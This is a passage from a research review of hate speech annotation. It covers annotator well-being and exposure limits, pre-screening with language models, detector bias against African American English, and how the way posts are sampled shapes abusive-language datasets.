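Most of the evidence concerns moderators, not annotators. Al Emadi and Zaghouani (2024), in *Emotional Toll and Coping Strategies*, set out to study hate speech annotators but lacked the ethics approval to interview any. They found no research on annotators' well-being, so they base their conclusion that the work damages mental and physical health on earlier literature about related work. They argue that annotators have the harder job because they must read each item closely enough to choose among several labels. But many moderators also see images and videos of violence and child abuse, so their symptoms may not show how reading text affects annotators.

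Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at one international company. On a standard questionnaire, 24.4% had moderate to severe psychological distress, and a third had scores suggesting clinical depression. Moderators who saw distressing content every day scored about 4.5 points higher on the 40-point distress scale than those who saw it weekly or monthly. The weekly or monthly group scored almost the same as those who saw it less often.

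That result seems to favour spreading abuse thinly, but the survey can't establish cause. Moderators reported how often they saw content they found distressing, and people who are already unwell may find more content distressing. Three quarters of the moderators reported seeing hate speech, but a third also reported seeing child sexual abuse material.

*HateBuffer* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to annotation. In it, 80 Korean speakers, most of them in their twenties and without experience as moderators, rated 100 news comments, half of them hateful. The control group, which read the comments unaltered, took 18 minutes on average. Its average mood fell from 12 to about 2 on a scale from −24 to +24, and its fatigue rose. That is a large change for 50 hateful comments, but no group read only harmless comments, so some of it may come from the tedium of rating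 100 items. The researchers measured mood immediately afterwards, so the study doesn't show how long the effect lasted.

In interviews, one participant said that hate aimed at their own gender would hurt more than hate aimed at an unnamed target. Another had begun to wonder whether some of the baseball players under attack really had done something wrong. These remarks support the concerns that abuse is harder to read when it targets the annotator's own group and that repeatedly reading one hostile view can sway annotators, but they come from a few people after a single session.

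### Does heavy exposure change the labels?

Annotators' judgements depend partly on what they have just read. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, examined three crowdsourced datasets and found that after labelling one item, annotators could be more or less likely to give the next item the same label. Beck, Eckman and colleagues, in *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, also found that judgements change with the order of the items.

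After reading a run of violent threats, annotators may find a sneer harmless and so miss implicit abuse. After 20 hateful posts by one author, they may expect the next to be hateful and label an ambiguous one that way, which would strengthen author bias. None of these studies tested whether either effect is more common under one sampling method than another. Showing posts in random order would help average out these effects, and researchers could measure them by placing the same posts in a mostly harmless batch and a mostly abusive one.

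Longer-term effects are harder to separate from learning. Guest and colleagues' annotators applied the counter-speech label less and less over the first few weeks. The researchers attribute this to practice in telling counter speech from remarks that merely favour women, and most of the early counter-speech labels were dropped after discussion. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) compared five versions of a form for labelling hateful and offensive tweets. The choice of version affected both the labels and the detectors trained on them. The results led the researchers to suspect order and fatigue effects, which they had not yet tested.

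### Limits, breaks and counselling

Wang and colleagues found that only nine of the papers in their survey discussed the well-being of annotators, participants or researchers. Those nine mention mental health support, briefings, regular check-ins and letting people leave at any time. Other teams may have protected their annotators without writing about it.

Many projects limit annotators' workload. *NLP for Counterspeech against Hate* (2024) recommends at most three hours a day, with breaks and regular meetings. *STEMTOX* (2025), a study of toxic memes, allowed 50 items a day and held a daily 15-minute well-being session. *HarmPot* (2024), which labelled texts for their potential to cause offline harm, allowed 200 texts a week and arranged counselling and a compulsory weekly meeting for "venting out". The table applies these limits to two kinds of data.

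| Limit | Posts a day | Abusive posts a day at 0.29% | Abusive posts a day at 56% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three hours a day, at 100 posts an hour | 300 | about 1 | 168 |
| 50 items a day | 50 | 0.1 | 28 |
| 200 texts a week, over five days | 40 | 0.1 | 22 |

Limiting annotators' hours therefore offers little protection when abuse is concentrated in the data. Limiting the number of abusive posts each annotator reads would work under any sampling method, but it slows the project. At 200 texts a week, one annotator would need 50 weeks to label 10,000 texts. *Building Arabic NLP from the Ground Up* (2026) suggests spreading the difficult material over a team instead of giving it to a few people.

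Some labour-saving procedures concentrate the abuse that one annotator reads. For *Assessing the impact of contextual information in hate speech detection* (2022), two people labelled every comment on a news article, and a third then read only the comments that at least one of them had marked as hateful, so the third person read a much higher proportion of hateful comments than the other two.

Annotators seldom seem to use the help they are offered. In the 2022 study, nobody used the option to skip an article for personal reasons. Vidgen and colleagues offered counselling, but nobody took it up. Perhaps nobody needed the help, or perhaps people didn't want their employer to know. Spence and DeMarco found that moderators who worried about the confidentiality of their company's well-being service had higher distress and more secondary trauma (symptoms from exposure to other people's suffering).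 Annotators lose less by stopping if they keep their pay. *Re-examining Sexism and Misogyny Classification with Annotator Attitudes* (2024) kept each round of labelling under 30 minutes and paid people who left early for the work they had completed.

There is little evidence that protections work. In Spence and DeMarco's survey, moderators who used the well-being service had less secondary trauma but not significantly less distress. Savio, Balammal and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators*, followed 311 moderators at TaskUs, an outsourcing company that employs the researchers and runs the resilience training they studied. Secondary trauma did not rise over the moderators' first 16 months or so, while burnout and resilience got slightly worse. But the study had no comparison group without the training, TaskUs screens applicants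 for psychological risk, and only 131 moderators remained at the last measurement. Those 131 had started with slightly less burnout and secondary trauma than the full group, so the results may look better than they would have if everyone had stayed.

Softening the text did not protect people either. Park and colleagues showed some participants comments with the target hidden, the offensive words paraphrased by a language model, or both. These participants' mood and fatigue worsened about as much as the control group's. They also rated the hateful comments as less severe, at 3.6 or 3.7 out of 5 on average against the control group's 3.9, so softening the text could skew annotators' labels.

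### Letting a language model read first

A language model can label posts before people see them, but annotators can still end up reading most of the abuse if they check every post it flags. Suppose researchers have 345,000 random tweets, of which 1,000 are hateful, and a model that catches 80% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones. It flags 800 hateful tweets and 6,880 harmless ones. If people check everything flagged, they read 7,680 tweets instead of 345,000, about 98% fewer. But they still read 800 of the 1,000 hateful tweets, and hateful tweets make up about 10% of what they read instead of 0.29%.

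To spare annotators the abuse itself, researchers would have to accept some of the model's labels without human review. They could do this for blatant abuse and send annotators only the doubtful posts. Annotators would then read fewer slurs and threats and more stereotypes and sarcasm. None of these studies measured whether that is easier on them.

Vidgen and colleagues' BERT detector found 66% of the explicit attacks on identities but 45% of the subtler ones. Their dataset has 1,026 labels for explicit attacks and 1,577 for subtler ones. If a detector with these rates were used to choose what annotators read, they would see about 676 explicit and 714 subtler attacks, and the subtler share would fall from 61% to 51%.

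The more familiar error with dialect is flagging too much. *Confronting Abusive Language Online* (Kiritchenko, Nejadgholi and Fraser, 2020) cites a 2019 finding that leading toxicity detectors were 1.5 times as likely to mark posts by Black writers as offensive, and even more likely to mark posts in African American English. People who know the dialect can correct these errors if they check the flagged posts, but if the model's labels stand, the errors become part of the training data.

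A first pass by a model also saves annotators less work in some countries than in others. Tonneau and colleagues prompted Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from 2024, to find hate speech in *HateDay*. Its average precision, which summarises precision over all levels of recall, was 13.4% on Indian tweets and 1.5% on Kenyan ones. A random ranking would score about the same as the prevalence, 1.7% in India and 0.2% in Kenya, so the model beat chance by a similar factor in both countries. But annotators of Kenyan tweets would still have to read many more harmless tweets for each hateful one it found. Current models are far more capable, so these scores don't show how well they would do.

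Researchers can check what a model misses by having people label a random sample of the posts it didn't flag. Annotators read almost no abuse this way, but they also find few of the model's misses. In the example above, 200 of the 337,320 unflagged tweets are hateful, so a random sample of 10,000 would contain about six, too few to show which dialects or kinds of abuse the model tends to miss.

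## Which dialects does the detector misjudge?

A detector can flag a dialect speaker's harmless posts because it has learned to treat the dialect's ordinary words as signs of abuse, or it can miss abuse because it never learned the dialect's insults. Which error occurs depends largely on how often the dialect appears in the training data and in which posts.

### How ordinary words become evidence

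The table shows two invented training sets of 10,000 posts, each 40% abusive. Set A comes from a search for insults that speakers of the dialect also use casually among friends. Set B comes from a site where few of the dialect's speakers post.

| Posts | Abusive | Harmless | Share abusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set A, in the dialect | 900 | 100 | 90% |
| Set A, all others | 3,100 | 5,900 | 34% |
| Set B, in the dialect | 4 | 6 | 40% |
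| Set B, all others | 3,996 | 5,994 | 40% |

Suppose one in five dialect posts, abusive or not, contains "finna", which means "about to". In set A, the word appears in 180 abusive posts (4.5% of all abusive posts) and 20 harmless ones (0.33% of all harmless posts), so it is 13.5 times as frequent among the abusive posts. A detector that learns this pattern will tend to flag anyone who writes "finna". This would happen even if every label in set A were correct, because the search left out nearly all the harmless posts that contain the word.

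In set B, dialect posts are abusive as often as other posts, so training shouldn't teach the detector to associate the dialect with abuse. But the set has only four abusive dialect posts. An insult that exists only in the dialect will probably appear once or not at all, and the detector will miss it.

### A corpus built from census data

Most of the evidence concerns African American English (AAE), a dialect with its own grammar, sounds and vocabulary that millions of people in the United States speak. Testing a detector on AAE requires tweets in the dialect, and a search for typical AAE words would miss the tweets that don't contain them. Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016), in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*, used location instead.

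They took 59.2 million geotagged tweets that 2.8 million users had sent from the United States in 2013. For each tweet, they looked up the percentages of Black, white, Hispanic and Asian residents in the census block group, an area that usually has 600 to 3,000 residents. They then averaged these percentages over each user's tweets. Someone who sent three tweets from a block group that was 60% Black and one from a block group that was 20% Black would get an average of 50% for Black residents.

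Next they fitted a statistical model that learned which words went with each of the four groups and estimated the mixture of language in each tweet. The model can therefore identify a tweet from a mostly Black neighbourhood as standard English. They then collected all 830,000 tweets from users whose language the model estimated to be at least 80% African American. The same rule for white-aligned language gave 7.3 million tweets.

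The result matches what linguists know about AAE. The spelling "sholl" for "sure" appeared about 1,800 times as often in the model's African American vocabulary as in the rest. The habitual "be", as in "I be tripping", appeared 12 times as often in the AAE corpus as in the white-aligned one.

The census figures describe a neighbourhood rather than the author, so someone who tweets mainly from work gets the figures for the area around the office. Many Black Americans don't use AAE, or use it only sometimes, and some of its speakers aren't Black. The 80% rule keeps the people who use AAE most consistently, so tests on the corpus are less informative about people who switch between dialects. The corpus also covers only users who attached coordinates, and Pavalanathan and Eisenstein found that these users use more regional wording than users located by their profiles.

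Blodgett and colleagues also found that filtering for English tweets, which researchers often do before any keyword search, removes a larger share of AAE than of other American English. A popular language-identification program classified 13.2% of the AAE tweets as not English, compared with 7.6% of the white-aligned ones. Twitter's own labels showed a smaller gap in the same direction. The team read 300 of the rejected tweets and found only three that were clearly in another language.

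### What tests in 2019 found

In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained a simple word-counting model on each of five Twitter datasets, including the 2017 keyword dataset that Davidson had helped to make. They tested the models on tweets collected by Blodgett and colleagues, 1.1 million by users who mostly wrote AAE and 14.5 million by users who mostly wrote white-aligned English. They repeatedly drew 1,000 tweets from each group and counted how many each model flagged.

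| Training dataset | Label | AAE tweets flagged | White-aligned tweets flagged | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy, 2016 | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
| Waseem, 2016 | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 |
| 2017 keyword dataset | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
| 2017 keyword dataset | Hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% | 2.6 |
| Golbeck and colleagues, 2017 | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |
| Founta and colleagues, 2018 | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |
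| Founta and colleagues, 2018 | Hateful | 11.1% | 6.1% | 1.8 |

The model trained on the Waseem and Hovy data labelled AAE tweets as racist less often than white-aligned tweets, but it gave that label to at most 0.3% of either group.

Nobody had labelled the test tweets for abuse, so some of the gap could reflect real differences in how often people swear or insult each other. That explanation is weaker for hate speech, because Davidson and colleagues would expect more racist hate speech in the white-aligned tweets, since African Americans are often its targets.

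A few words account for much of the gap. The spelling of the n-word that ends in "-a", which African Americans typically use innocuously, appeared in 2.25% of the AAE tweets and 0.15% of the white-aligned ones. Among tweets that contained it, the model trained on the 2017 dataset labelled AAE tweets offensive 1.2 times as often as white-aligned ones, down from 2.7 times among all tweets, and it labelled a slightly larger share of the white-aligned tweets hate speech. But among tweets containing "bitch", the model trained on the 2018 data labelled 7.4% of the AAE tweets hateful and 2.7% of the white-aligned ones.

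The same counts show how a search list can favor one dialect. A search for the "-a" spelling collects AAE tweets at 15 times the rate of white-aligned ones. The "-er" spelling, which people generally regard as a racist slur, is very rare in both groups (0.005% and 0.004%), so searching for it favors neither dialect much. Davidson and colleagues think this is why the 2017 dataset contains so much AAE. Its makers started with a long list of terms, and those common among AAE speakers turned up more often on Twitter.

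In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) trained a small neural network on the 2017 dataset, tested it on held-out tweets, and sorted those tweets by dialect using Blodgett and colleagues' model. Among tweets that annotators had not labeled offensive, the detector flagged 46.3% of the AAE tweets as offensive, compared with 9.0% of the white-aligned ones.

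Yet the detector was more accurate on AAE tweets, at 94.3% against 87.5%. That is possible only if very few of the AAE tweets were labeled non-offensive. The detector misjudged 5.7% of all AAE tweets, including 46.3% of the non-offensive ones, so non-offensive tweets can be at most 12% of the total (5.7 ÷ 46.3). At least 88% of the AAE tweets in the test data were therefore labeled offensive, which is close to set A in the invented example.

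A detector trained on the 2018 data by Founta and colleagues was too strict with AAE tweets, wrongly marking 26.0% of them as abusive, against 4.5% of white-aligned tweets. It was too lenient with white-aligned tweets, labelling as normal 30.5% of those that annotators had called abusive, hateful or spam, against 4.2% of such AAE tweets.

Sap and colleagues then used tweets by survey participants who had reported their own race, so they did not have to guess it from a neighbourhood. The detector trained on the 2017 data gave the offensive label an average probability of 20.0% on tweets by African American participants and 13.5% on tweets by white ones. The gap between dialects in the census-based collection was wider, at 38.7% and 18.5%. One would expect this difference if many of the African American participants seldom wrote in AAE.

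These percentages describe the detectors of 2019. Newer systems have replaced the models in both studies, but the datasets are still in circulation, so newer models can be trained on the same examples.

### Telling annotators the dialect

Sap and colleagues also tested whether the labels depend on what annotators know. They took 1,351 tweets from the 2017 and 2018 datasets and paid separate groups of crowdworkers to say whether each tweet could offend them or anyone else. One group saw only the text. Another also saw the tweet's likely dialect, and a third saw the author's likely race, inferred from the dialect. Five people from each group rated each tweet. The table gives the share of ratings of AAE tweets that were a plain "yes".

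| What annotators saw | Offensive to anyone | Offensive to the annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Text and likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Text and likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

The fall in "offensive to anyone" ratings was statistically significant in both groups that received extra information. The fall in "offensive to the annotator" ratings was significant only in the group that saw the likely race.

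The instructions named the dialect and explained that certain words are considered harmless in AAE, which told annotators roughly what to conclude. Some annotators may also have softened their ratings to avoid seeming prejudiced, as Sap and colleagues acknowledge. About three quarters of the annotators were white, so the experiment doesn't show how AAE speakers would have labelled the tweets. A fall in offensive ratings also doesn't by itself prove that the new ratings are more accurate. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), a survey, warns that showing annotators the author's race can sometimes encourage their biases.

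Still, annotators labeled the same text differently depending on what they knew about its author. If they see only isolated tweets, the detector learns the labels they give when they know little about the author. User-based and page-based sampling may help, because timelines and threads give more clues about how a person normally writes, but only if annotators see them.

### Cities, countries and varieties of Spanish

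Lwowski, Rad and Rios (2022), in *Measuring Geographic Performance Disparities of Offensive Language Classifiers*, compared how well detectors perform across 15 American cities. They trained five types of detector on OLID, a keyword-sampled dataset of 14,100 English tweets, and tested them on 14,090 tweets from those cities. The city tweets came from a collection about Covid-19 in early 2020, which they filtered with lists of offensive and Covid-related words.

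Average F1 for offensive tweets ranged from 0.59 in Houston to 0.72 in Detroit. Some of that gap comes from the share of offensive tweets in each sample rather than from language. The share was 40% in Detroit and 32% in Houston, and F1 tends to rise with it. Random guessing scored 0.46 in Detroit and 0.38 in Houston. But the share can't explain all the differences between cities, because detectors did better in Miami than in Houston, though only 23% of the Miami tweets were offensive.

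The share of harmless tweets wrongly flagged doesn't have this problem. It ranged from 9.3% in Miami to 16.7% in Phoenix. Across all cities together, it was 15.4% for AAE tweets and 9.2% for standard English. Cities with a larger Black population did not have noticeably higher rates (the correlation was 0.10). This is not very surprising, because with a gap of 6.2 percentage points between dialects, a city where AAE made up 10 points more of the harmless tweets would have a rate only 0.6 points higher, and the cities differed by as much as 7.4 points for other reasons.

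Lwowski and colleagues found some of those reasons by reading the offensive tweets that the best detector had missed. Cities near the Mexican border had many racist tweets about migrants, such as ones calling them a "horde". In New Orleans, Philadelphia and Memphis, the detector often missed swear words with altered spellings. Neither problem involves a dialect's grammar. A test by place helps a moderator who wants to know how well a detector will work in Phoenix, but it doesn't separate the effect of dialect from the effects of local topics and habits.

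Differences between countries can be much larger. In *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media*, Ghosh, Jurgens and colleagues (2021) examined Perspective, Jigsaw's tool for scoring how toxic a text is from 0 to 1, using 73 million tweets from India, Pakistan, Nigeria, Ghana, Jamaica, Mexico and the Philippines. For each country, they listed words that were unusually common in the tweets that Perspective scored as toxic. They then replaced "person" with each word in 33 template sentences, such as "I am going to the movies with a person", and recorded how the score changed.

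Perspective scored some harmless sentences too high and some abusive ones too low. "You are a Tamilian!" scored 0.74, while "You are a Californian!" scored 0.17. An English sentence containing a strong Hindi swear word scored 0.10, and the same sentence with the English equivalent scored 0.97. "Presstitute", an insult for journalists that is common in India, also had little effect on the score.

To check which words were offensive, Ghosh and colleagues recruited 25 raters in each country. The Indian raters agreed that the words that wrongly raised the score were no more offensive than words that had little effect on it. Nigerian raters found some of the supposedly harmless words more offensive than the researchers had expected. Because the researchers began with tweets that Perspective had already scored as toxic, their word lists would omit a local slur that appears only in low-scoring tweets.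 The method therefore probably understates how many insults the tool misses.

For Spanish, Castillo-López and colleagues concluded in 2023 that a detector for one national variety performs worse when its training data leave out the others. A word like *fregar* has an undertone in Spain that it lacks in Ecuador, so a detector that learned the word in one country could raise false alarms in the other. As with the American cities, though, a change of country also changes who is attacked and which events users argue about, so differences in language explain only part of the drop in performance.

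### Do current systems still differ?

Some widely used detectors misjudge African American English (AAE). In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) ran toxic-bert, a freely available BERT-based detector, on texts in AAE and standard American English. On average, the AAE texts scored 1.8 times as high for toxicity and 8.8 times as high for "identity hate".

A ratio of average scores doesn't show how many posts a platform would remove, because that depends on the threshold the platform chooses. If harmless posts averaged 0.09 in AAE and 0.05 in the other dialect, a platform that removed everything above 0.9 might delete almost none of either, while one that sent everything above 0.08 to moderators would review far more of the AAE posts. Ghimire built an interactive tool with an adjustable threshold to show this effect.

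The most recent broad test compares languages, not dialects. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested five open systems in 11 languages. The systems ranged from a keyword list to two current guard models, which are language models trained to tell safe text from unsafe.

The test used sets of hateful and harmless sentences that share the same charged words. For example, "queer" can be an insult or appear in "We fought hard for queer rights". The researchers measured how reliably each system ranked the hateful sentences above the harmless ones, and compared this with an individual native speaker's accuracy on the same sentences.

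More capable systems did better in nine of the 11 languages. In Arabic and romanised Hindi (Hindi written in Latin letters), they remained close to random guessing, so the gap between the languages they handled best and worst grew as the systems improved. Of the 55 combinations of system and language, 51 did worse than the native speaker. The romanised Hindi result is the most relevant to dialect, because it is the informal written form of a language that also has a standard script.

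Sabadin and colleagues also show why it is risky to judge fairness by false alarms alone, as much of the work on AAE does. A system that can't process a language may flag almost nothing in it, so it will have very few false alarms and appear to treat that language's speakers most fairly while leaving them unprotected. Raising the threshold for a dialect has a similar effect, since it spares harmless posts but also lets through more of the abuse that the dialect's speakers receive.

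Some tests of general-purpose language models cover only one variety. In *Exploring Large Language Models for Hate Speech Detection in Rioplatense Spanish*, Pérez, Miguel and Cotik compared ChatGPT 3.5, Mixtral and Aya with a BERT detector on the Spanish of the River Plate region. This comparison can show which system is best for the region, but not whether the models do worse there than on Spanish from elsewhere. The three general-purpose models are also well behind current ones.

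In most of the languages tested, newer systems are better at telling a hostile use of a word from a friendly one. These results don't show whether the best current models have closed the gap for AAE, because the evidence of a gap comes from older detectors.

### Posts, labels or the underlying model?

A detector could learn to associate a dialect with abuse from the posts researchers sampled, the labels annotators gave them, or the language model developers started with. All three can produce the same false alarms, so to separate their effects, researchers need to change one while keeping the other two constant.

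| Possible cause | What to change | What to keep the same | Closest evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | How researchers choose the posts | Annotators, guidelines, starting model | One tool scored on keyword-heavy and ordinary tweets |
| Labelling | Who the annotators are or what they know | Posts, starting model | The experiment by Sap and colleagues, which stopped at the labels |
| Underlying model | The model that developers start with | Posts, labels | Word-counting models, and the retraining test by Ghosh and colleagues |

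Sap and colleagues scored several sets of tweets with Perspective. The correlation between a tweet's AAE score and its toxicity score was 0.45 in the 2018 dataset, but only 0.06 among 100,000 random tweets from the census-based collection. The tool was the same, so the difference came from the tweets. Datasets that oversample offensive words contain AAE tweets that are unusually likely to include profanity, which makes the dialect look more toxic than it is in ordinary use. Part of the drop may arise because AAE tweets are scarcer in a random sample, which by itself lowers a correlation.

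Founta and colleagues described their 2018 dataset as mostly random, but 32,115 of the 99,996 released tweets (32%) are abusive or hateful, compared with about 4% of the team's random sample. Most of the released abuse must therefore come from the boosted part, so the dialect gap in detectors trained on this dataset doesn't show what a random sample would produce. *Examining Racial Bias in an Online Abuse Corpus with Structural Topic Modeling* (2020) finds that certain topics in the dataset are both unusually common in AAE and unusually likely to be labelled abusive. Either the choice of tweets or the annotators' judgement could explain that.

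The experiment by Sap and colleagues is the clearest evidence that annotators' labels contribute to the problem. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) also found that people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAE as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. Expertise doesn't obviously help, since feminist and anti-racist activists labelled the Waseem dataset and the model trained on it still called AAE tweets sexist twice as often as white-aligned ones. To measure how much the labels matter, researchers would need to train one detector on labels from annotators who saw only the text and another on labels from annotators who knew the dialect, and compare their false alarms.

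*Underlying model.* A gap between dialects can arise without a pretrained language model, since Davidson and colleagues' models only counted words. Pretraining may add to it. Ghosh and colleagues trained a small version of BERT on comments from news sites and found 120 words that biased its scores. They deleted every training comment that contained any of those words and trained again. The bias remained, and F1 fell from 0.70 to 0.60. They concluded that the pretrained model was probably responsible, but the remaining comments could also have taught some of the bias through related words. For example, "mosque" may still appear in hostile comments after every comment containing "Muslim" is deleted.

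A result from New Zealand also shows that the underlying model matters. When Wong first trained the model on 50,000 unlabelled New Zealand tweets, its macro F1 on the labelled data rose from 0.59 to 0.77. The test tweets came from the 2017 dataset, not from New Zealand, so the gain may reflect exposure to the informal style of tweets in general. Repeating the experiment with 50,000 American tweets would show whether it mattered that the tweets came from New Zealand.

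Detectors may not need to rely on dialect to find abuse. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Xia, Field and Tsvetkov, 2020) used adversarial training, which teaches a detector to recognise abuse while penalising it for relying on signs of AAE. The detector raised far fewer false alarms on AAE and lost little of its general performance. But the paper had to measure that performance on an existing hate speech dataset, whose labels may have the same bias.

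The evidence supports both sampling and labelling as causes of the detector's errors on African American English (AAE), but nobody has measured how much each contributes. For insults from countries that English-language datasets barely cover, the more likely cause is a shortage of examples in both the labelled data and the pretraining text.

### What is known about user-based and page-based samples

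Nearly all of this evidence comes from keyword datasets. The closest test of a dataset that relies on a few prolific accounts is in an appendix where Sap and colleagues repeated their analysis on the Waseem and Hovy data. The detector looked fair on held-back tweets from that dataset, wrongly calling 2.8% of AAE tweets and 2.7% of white-aligned tweets sexist. But on the census-based collection, it gave AAE tweets an average 17.5% probability of being sexist, compared with 8.2% for white-aligned ones.

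The held-out tweets could hardly have revealed the gap, because the same two accounts wrote most of the sexist tweets in both the training and held-out sets. Sap and colleagues therefore advise caution about the results.

The word "bitch" explains part of the outside gap. In Davidson and colleagues' tests, the model trained on this dataset labelled about 95% of tweets containing it sexist, in either dialect. The word was in 1.7% of AAE tweets and 0.5% of white-aligned ones, which accounts for about 1.2 of the 3.5 percentage points between the two groups. The detector had learned to treat the word as a sure sign of sexism from authors who used it that way, so it could produce this part of the gap without having learned anything about AAE.

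Toxic-bert's developers trained it on the Kaggle competition's Wikipedia comments, a sample boosted with blocked users' posts. Ghimire's result shows that a dialect gap can appear without a keyword search, but it doesn't establish that choosing blocked users caused the gap, since the labels and the pretrained BERT model could also have contributed.

User-based sampling could reduce false alarms if researchers included AAE speakers among the chosen accounts and kept their harmless posts. The dialect's ordinary words would then appear mostly in harmless tweets in the training data. If researchers choose only suspected abusers, the effect depends on who they are. A sample with no AAE speakers gives the detector no examples of the dialect, while a sample drawn from a search for slurs may include many people who use those words among friends.

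With page-based sampling, the dialects in the data depend on who posts on the chosen pages or forums. A white-supremacist forum probably has almost no friendly uses of racial slurs, so a detector trained there can hardly learn that they exist. A page popular with AAE speakers would have many. Page-based sampling can also make a way of writing look like a sign of abuse, as with the mixed Hindi and English in Kumar and colleagues' data.

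To compare the sampling methods directly, researchers could collect three sets of posts from the same group of AAE speakers: posts that match a list of slurs, a random selection from their timelines, and their comments on a few popular pages. The same annotators would label all three sets, and the researchers would train a detector on each, with equal numbers of posts and equal shares of abuse. They would then test the detectors on a random sample of posts by other AAE speakers, counting both false alarms and missed abuse, to see how much the choice of training posts affects errors on the dialect.

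## Which targets and kinds of abuse does the detector miss?

A detector can also miss abuse in standard English if its training data contain few posts of the same kind or few attacks on the same group. The way researchers choose posts affects how much of the abuse is explicit and whom it attacks.

### Explicit and implicit abuse in six datasets

In 2019, Wiegand and colleagues compared six often-cited English datasets. To make the scores comparable, they merged every kind of abuse in each dataset into one class and trained the same simple word-based model, FastText, on each. They counted an abusive post as explicit if it contained a word from a lexicon of abusive words.

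Three of the datasets are boosted random samples. The other three come from topics, search terms or pages that were chosen because abuse was expected there. The last column below gives the average macro F1 of a detector trained on each dataset and tested on the other five.

| Dataset | Source | How the makers chose posts | Abusive share | Explicit share of the abuse | Macro F1, same dataset | Average macro F1, other five |
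|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle | Wikipedia | Random, plus comments by blocked users | 9.6% | 76.9% | 88.2% | 69.7% |
| Founta and colleagues, 2018 | Twitter | Random, plus negative tweets with offensive words | 14.1% | 75.9% | 87.3% | 69.4% |
| Razavi and colleagues, 2010 | Various | Boosted random | 31.9% | 64.7% | 83.3% | 65.6% |
| Warner and Hirschberg, 2012 | Various | Topics likely to attract abuse | 14.3% | 51.3% | 71.8% | 54.9% |
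| Waseem and Hovy, 2016 | Twitter | Search terms and prolific users | 35.3% | 44.4% | 80.5% | 58.4% |
| Kumar and colleagues, 2018 | Facebook | Chosen pages | 58.1% | 32.7% | 70.4% | 62.6% |

The 2018 Twitter data in this comparison had 59,357 tweets, fewer than the full release, and a lower share of abuse.

F1 falls roughly in step with the share of abusive posts that contain an abusive word, as expected of a model that learns from words. The exception is the Waseem and Hovy dataset, where the model scored 80.5% although fewer than half of the abusive tweets contain such a word. A few accounts wrote most of those abusive tweets, which made the tweets easier to recognise.

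The divide is clearer when models are tested on a dataset other than the one they were trained on. The score was at least 70% between any two of the boosted random samples, but 53% to 62% between any two of the other three datasets. Random guessing would score about 50%. A model trained on the Kaggle comments scored 85.8% on the 2018 tweets, only 1.5 points below a model trained on those tweets. The model trained on Waseem and Hovy's tweets scored only 60.9% on the 2018 tweets, which come from the same platform, so a change of platform can't explain all of the drop.

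Models trained on the boosted random samples also scored only 60% to 66% on the other three datasets. They had learned mostly from explicit abuse, while about half or more of the abuse in those datasets is implicit. But the teams also defined abuse differently. Kumar and colleagues, for instance, counted covert aggression, which some of the others might have labelled harmless.

Wiegand and colleagues did not determine why the boosted random samples contain more explicit abuse. Most abuse on social media may be explicit, or annotators may notice explicit abuse more easily. In the 2018 dataset, the boosting also contributed, because the added tweets had to contain an offensive word.

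The share of abuse that is explicit also varies by type within the same dataset. Yin and Zubiaga found a listed slur or profanity in 87% of the offensive tweets in the 2018 sample, but in only 54% of the hateful ones. A detector trained on that sample could therefore score well overall while missing much of the hate speech, which is rarer and less explicit.

### Topics that pass for abuse

Wiegand and colleagues also ranked words by how strongly they were associated with abusive posts, using pointwise mutual information. In the 2018 tweets, the top ten were all swear words, slurs or insults. In the Waseem and Hovy data, the top ten included "commentator", "football", "announcer" and "sport", because many of the sexist tweets were about whether women should commentate on football.

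To test how a detector handles such words, the team trained a model on the Waseem and Hovy data and ran it on 500 other tweets that mentioned football or sport. The model flagged 70% of them (about 350), but the team read the tweets and judged at most 5% (25) abusive. At least 325 of the flags were therefore wrong, and precision was at most 7%.

A detector that relies on topic words, such as football terms, is also less likely to catch abuse on other subjects, such as a sexist remark about women doctors. When the team deleted 25 topic words (about 0.2% of the vocabulary) from the Waseem and Hovy data, macro F1 on held-back tweets fell from 80.5% to 74.7%. Deleting the 17 search terms instead lowered it to 76.3%, because they had also become clues to the label. The true effect is probably larger, since the team looked for topic words only among the 100 words most associated with abuse.

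The other two datasets also had false signals. In Warner and Hirschberg's data, "CBS" and "Hollywood" were among the most predictive words, because of the antisemitic claim that Jews control the American media. Almost 80% of the 256 mentions of "Jew" were in abusive posts, so a detector would learn to treat the word as a sign of abuse. In the comments that Kumar and colleagues gathered from Facebook pages, common Arabic names such as Azan and Nahid were strongly associated with aggression. A detector trained on these comments could flag a harmless remark because it mentions someone with one of these names.

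### The same comments, sampled in two ways

The six datasets differ in platform as well as sampling method, so either could explain the pattern. Razo and Kübler (2020), in *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, avoided this problem by applying two sampling strategies to the same comments. They used the Kaggle collection of Wikipedia comments and a second Kaggle collection of 1.8 million comments from the commenting platform Civil Comments. From each, they drew 20,000 comments at random and 20,000 that contained words on contentious topics, such as "immigration", "muslim" and "feminism". They repeated each draw three times and trained a support vector machine, an older type of classifier, on each sample.

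Civil Comments was also sampled for comments that mentioned Trump, to test a narrower topic. The shares of explicit abuse below are based on a list of 151 words that native speakers judged abusive.

| Source | Sampling | Abusive share | Explicit share of the abuse | F1 for the abusive class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | Random | 9.5% | 64% | 65.6% |
| Wikipedia | Contentious topics | 6.2% | 65% | 52.0% |
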